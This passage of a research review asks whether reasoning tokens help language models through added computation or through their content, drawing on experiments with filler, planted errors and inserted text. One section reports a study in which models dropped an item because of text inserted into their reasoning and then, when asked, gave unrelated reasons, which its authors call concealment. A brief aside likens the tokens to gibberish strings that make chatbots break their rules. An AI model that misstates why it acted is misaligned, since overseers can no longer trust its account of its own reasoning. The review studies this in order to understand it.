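Many published declines don't show that adding tokens lowered accuracy. When researchers sort finished chains by length, early mistakes can make the long ones look worse, and when they average over unfinished chains, they leave out the good ones that have already finished. Even the 3.6-point drop that Zhou, Rong and Lin measured after a model had reached a right answer is compatible with length having no effect. Suppose a model has a 96% chance of being right on some question at every length. If an experimenter picks moments when it is right and lets it continue, it will be right 96% of the time afterwards. Accuracy falls from 100% to 96% only because the experimenter chose starting points where the model was right.

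Some declines are harder to dismiss. Claude models miscounted fruit more often when they had larger reasoning budgets, and repeatedly adding "Wait" lowered a small model's accuracy on GSM8K from 87% to 70%. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, GPT-4.1's accuracy also fell with very long filler, which contains no written steps that could mislead the model. The second step of the argument is therefore true in at least some settings.

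Whether such a decline counts against the pure account depends on its cause. If 16,000 tokens of any kind would have spread the model's attention too thinly, the decline is consistent with even the strict version, on which only the number of tokens matters. If "Wait" lowers accuracy by suggesting that the model has made a mistake, the strict version is false because the wording matters. It would also be false if a word's meaning raised accuracy.

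When the added text contains no misleading information, a fall in accuracy isn't necessarily caused by length either. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, put unhelpful text at the start of a model's chain of thought and let the model continue. The text was rambling with no information about the question, reasoning about a different question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, or flawed reasoning about the right question. They tested five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on maths, science and programming. All four kinds of text lowered accuracy, by up to 92% of its original value, though the rambling was among the less harmful. The rambling contained nothing false about the question, but it included phrases such as "I know the answer to this", which may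 have led the models to finish without working anything out.

### Which versions of the account survive

A genuine decline in accuracy is compatible with even the strict version of the account, unless its defender adds that more tokens never hurt. Comparisons at nearly equal length refute the strict version. In Wang and Reid's test, for example, all six models did better with real reasoning than with padding.

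The workspace version, on which extra positions give a model room to compute, can still explain part of the benefit. *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* stresses that this room doesn't allow more sequential steps, so the workspace version can't explain any benefit that comes from those steps.

Wang and Reid allow for a broader account, in which different token sequences give a model different opportunities to compute. They add that behavioural experiments may be unable to distinguish useful wording from useful computation. Almost any result could fit this broader account, but it is no longer a pure added-computation account, because the choice of tokens also matters.

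### Errors that follow what the chain says

A decline in accuracy counts against the pure account if accuracy changes when an experimenter edits the content but keeps the length about the same. The evidence is strongest when the text leads to the specific wrong answer given, as when Claude Opus 4 doubled an irrelevant percentage and answered "26 games".

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, looked for such errors on a large scale. They took chains that had led Gemma-2-9B to the right answer, put a mistake into one step, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The table shows how often the final answer was then wrong.

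| Benchmark | Gemma's ordinary accuracy | Wrong after the planted mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu conclude that the written steps constrain the answer more tightly on tasks that are harder for the model. However, they also used different kinds of mistakes across benchmarks, changing numbers or operations on GSM8K and inserting false statements on the other two. They therefore also tested false statements on GSM8K, which led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time, and altered numbers on an arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard, which did so 64.5% of the time.

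By their calculation, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation they could explain and the kind of mistake for only 0.8%. But the kind of mistake seems to matter a lot on that arithmetic task. On it and two similar tasks, false statements led to wrong answers in only 19% to 24% of cases, about a third of the rate for altered numbers. This gap is probably because the next step needs the number but not the statement, and a difference in the number of tokens could hardly explain it.

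Some wrong answers in these tests did not come from the planted mistake. A model that restarts partway through a hard problem may go wrong for other reasons. In one sample of BIG-Bench Hard cases counted as errors carried forward, two human annotators judged that the model had ignored the mistake in 40% of them. On GSM8K, the model still had the question and the earlier correct steps, so it could redo the faulty one. The low rate there therefore doesn't show that the chain is useless.

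Yang and colleagues found a cruder example of errors that depend on the text of the chain. They inserted just the first tenth of a chain about another question into the 70-billion-parameter model's own chain. In 28 of the 30 failures they read, the model continued in the style of the inserted text. Large models could nearly always identify such text as irrelevant when asked directly, but they still made errors when it was in their own chain. The smallest model performed best with the inserted text, scoring about 1.3 times as high as the largest.

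The content of some steps makes no measurable difference to accuracy. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), the experimenters replaced one step with text of the same length from another problem. The step came after the model seemed to have settled on its answer. Accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, no more than would be expected by chance. The exception was PrOntoQA, a logic benchmark whose steps depend closely on each other, where accuracy fell by 8.8 points. These results fit the content account, since information can only help if a later step still needs it. They don't show that the replaced tokens were useful as computation, because the model might have done equally well without them.

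### Help through computation, harm through content

A defender of the pure account could reply that tokens improve answers only by adding computation, but can worsen them through their content. On this view, a right number in the chain helps only because writing it added a forward pass, even though a wrong number misleads the model. This is consistent with the account as stated, which covers only how tokens improve answers.

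It is hard to see how wrong intermediate results could affect a model's answer if correct ones don't. If writing 5 instead of the correct 3 changes the answer, some later forward pass must have read the 5 and calculated with it. The same pass would have used a correct 3 in the same way. The model can't use only the wrong numbers, since a model that could detect them would correct them. Accepting this means giving up the pure added-computation account, because the answer then depends on the content of the reasoning as well as on the added computation.

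The reply can also be tested by giving a model correct steps, filler or wrong steps of the same length. If tokens help only through computation, models should do no better with correct steps than with harmless filler, and should do worse only with wrong steps. Wang and Reid's padding did little harm, but models still did better with real reasoning, so content helps as well as harms, at least for the six models they tested. The reply is more plausible for particular stretches of text, such as the fifth repetition of a check, where the content no longer helps but might still contain a mistake.

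### From uninformative steps to added computation

The opposite inference has similar weaknesses. If accuracy rises when an experimenter adds steps that seem to carry no information, the experimenter might conclude that added computation explains the gain.

Often the steps carry information, as the added checks and restated totals in Jin and colleagues' prompts did. Text that fails a formal check is a harder case. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on school maths problems with solutions in a fixed format, so that a program could check every step. Models trained on solutions to unrelated problems still answered 82% of familiar kinds of problem correctly, without ever writing a valid solution. The paper cautions that an invalid solution doesn't show that no useful reasoning took place inside the model. It also doesn't show that the invalid text served as extra computation.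 Evidence for that would require the models to do worse when they answered without the text, and about as well when filler replaced it.

Added tokens can also help in ways other than adding computation. Qwen3-235B, for example, gained from filler that couldn't draw on the question. Even when a gain does come from added computation, it shows only that computation helps, not that nothing else does. The pure account requires both, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that filler recovered only a small share of the benefit of reasoning for Claude Opus 4.5.

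### Which causes of decline need content?

Researchers have proposed several causes for falling accuracy, and only some of them involve what the tokens say.

| Proposed cause | How it lowers accuracy | Does it need content? |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated errors | A wrong step misleads later steps | Yes, because a row of dots has no steps to get wrong |
| Attention spread over more tokens | The tokens that matter get less weight | No, the number of tokens can be enough |
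| Wider spread of answers | The model gives its best answer less often | Not in the formula, though in the experiments the word "Wait" may have caused the spread |
| Distraction | The model uses an irrelevant detail | Yes, but the detail may come from the question and not the chain |
| Abandoned attempts | Wrong working stays in the text and influences what follows | Probably, though deleting an attempt also shortens the text |
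| Failure to stop | The model reconsiders a right answer, or runs out of tokens | Reconsidering does, running out doesn't |

The last row comes from *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026). They describe reasoning as a loop in which a model proposes an approach, works it out and checks it, and they attribute overthinking mainly to poor control of this loop. They cite research that found that models' internal numbers contain signals of whether an answer is right, but that models don't reliably use these signals to stop. They also cite work that found that overthinking often begins when a model's quick first answer conflicts with its later reasoning. This conflict depends on the content of the reasoning, so it can't arise when a row of dots replaces the reasoning.

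The causes can also act together. A long attempt that the model later abandons may spread the model's attention over more tokens, supply a wrong number and use up tokens needed to finish. Falling accuracy alone doesn't show how much each effect contributes, so researchers have to change one at a time.

### The view that the tokens aren't reasoning

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop calling the tokens a model writes before its answer reasoning or thinking. They say this text need not lead to the answer in any way a reader could follow. They also criticize the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported in its R1 model. A person who says "aha" may have had a sudden insight, but they point out that the model's next forward pass differs from the previous one only in having one more token as input. That is a good reason not to infer an insight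 from the word, but it doesn't show that the word has no effect, since a single "Wait" can change what a model writes next.

Their main evidence is the maze experiments, in which small models trained on searches swapped in from other mazes still found the right path. Accuracy was high when the searches in the training data were all correct or all swapped, but dipped when the two were mixed. They infer that the models need a consistent pattern, and that the meaning of the text may not matter. This could well be true of training, but it doesn't show whether a trained model uses the text it writes when it answers.

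They also make a tentative proposal about how the tokens help. For a task T, there may be some additional text PA (for "prompt augmentation") that makes a model more likely to solve it:

P(model solves T given T + PA) > P(model solves T given T alone).

A reasoning model has learned to produce such text for each task, and the text needn't mean anything to a person. Kambhampati and colleagues compare it to strings of gibberish that can make a chatbot break its rules.

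This proposal is much closer to the content account than to the pure added-computation account. It implies that which text helps depends on the task, so text that helps on one task should help less on another, even at the same length. Someone can therefore deny that the tokens are reasoning in the human sense and still hold that their content is what helps. Kambhampati and colleagues make this point when they exempt from their criticism research into how the tokens help the model.

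### From causing an answer to being the reason for it

If editing a chain of thought changes the answer, the chain plays a causal role. Its position alone doesn't show this because, as Lanham and colleagues noted, text that comes before an answer needn't cause it. But the effect of editing doesn't show that the model acts for the reasons the chain gives. A driver who glances at a note that says "turn left, the bridge is closed" might take in only "turn left". The note would then cause the turn, but the closed bridge wouldn't be the driver's reason for it.

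An experiment by Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, illustrates the gap. They asked three models for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, each with an item that the models almost always include. They then inserted an instruction to leave that item out into the model's chain of thought. Some instructions gave a mild reason, for example that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Others gave an extreme reason, such as that Einstein was human and the writer hated humans. Afterwards, they asked the model why it had left the item out.

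| Model | Item still listed, mild reason | Item still listed, extreme reason | Gave the inserted reason when asked, mild | Gave the inserted reason when asked, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

Without a remark, the models listed the item more than 99% of the time, so the inserted text affected their answers. But every remark contained an instruction as well as a reason, and the instruction may account for most of the effect. Qwen3-235B left the item out about equally often whichever reason it was given. DeepSeek-R1 left it out more often when given the extreme reason, perhaps because those remarks contained the instruction twice and partly in capital letters.

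The extreme reason, hatred of humans, would also apply to every other great scientist, so a model acting on it should have refused to list any of them. In the example that Hao and colleagues show, the model gives a list without Einstein.

The models' own explanations don't show whether they used the inserted reason or only followed the instruction. When asked why it had left out Einstein, one model said that he overshadows other scientists who also deserve a mention, which had nothing to do with the inserted text. Hao and colleagues describe such answers as concealment. The answers misstate what caused the omission, but repeating the inserted reason could also have been misleading if the model had followed only the instruction.

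Changing the reason while keeping the instruction out would give better evidence. If a model leaves out Einstein because pseudoscientists misuse his name, it should also leave out others whose names they misuse, and it should put him back if the chain later corrects the claim. Passing such tests would show that the answer depends on the stated reason in the right way. Results on reasoning length can't settle whether that is enough to count as acting for a reason.

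### A decisive experiment

The most direct way to compare the accounts is to keep the question and the length fixed and change only the text before the answer. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proposes comparing a direct answer with answers given after the model's own chain, a correct chain, a minimally corrupted chain and an irrelevant chain of matched length. Boman says experiments are under way but hasn't reported results yet.

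Suppose a shop has 14 boxes of 6 pens, and 9 pens are broken. The correct chain works out that 14 × 6 = 84 and stops before the subtraction, so that the model can't copy the answer, 75. The corrupted chain is identical except that it says 64. If the model uses the written number, it will answer 55, which it would be unlikely to reach otherwise. If the change merely disrupts the model, its wrong answers should vary. The irrelevant chain solves a different problem. It is useful to add a chain of filler, such as counting, because Yang and colleagues' results suggest that irrelevant reasoning is itself harmful.

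The table shows what each account predicts when all the chains have the same length.

| Chain before the answer | Strict version | Workspace version | Help through computation, harm through content | Content account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | Same accuracy as with every other chain | Gain over a direct answer | Gain, reduced by any mistakes in it | Gain where its steps are right and useful |
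| Correct | Same | Same gain | Full gain | Largest gain |
| Slightly corrupted | Same | Same gain | Lower accuracy, often with the answer 55 | Lower accuracy, often with the answer 55 |
| Irrelevant | Same | Same gain, unless it disrupts the model | Same gain, unless it distracts the model | No gain, and a loss if it distracts the model |
| Filler | Same | Same gain, unless it disrupts the model | Full gain, unless it disrupts the model | No gain |

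Testing a model with a corrupted chain separates the accounts on which content matters from those on which it doesn't. Comparing the correct chain with filler then shows whether content also helps. Models that benefit from filler will probably still be less accurate after it than after the correct chain. The gain from a direct answer to filler would then show how much of the benefit comes from room to compute, and the further gain from filler to the correct chain would show how much comes from content.

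In this test, the model has to answer immediately after the chain, because otherwise it could correct the mistake. The wrong answers that Zhou, Rong and Lin planted usually swayed the model's immediate answer, but became its final answer only 5.0% of the time when it could continue. The questions also have to be hard enough that the model needs the written step. Jia and Mu's results suggest that Gemma would ignore most mistakes in a problem as easy as the one about pens, so that example shows the design but wouldn't make a good test.

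The supplied chains should also look like text the model might write. An experimenter could sample many chains from the same model and pick a correct one that is as long as the model's own. Padding a short chain to the right length would add another kind of text and make the comparison harder to interpret.

To study falling accuracy, the experimenter would repeat the whole procedure at several lengths, perhaps 500, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. If accuracy fell by the same amount after every kind of chain, the likely cause would be the number of tokens. If it fell after the model's own chains but not after correct chains of the same length, the cause would be what the model had written. The test is practical mainly on models with public weights, because the experimenter has to write the chain and force an immediate answer.
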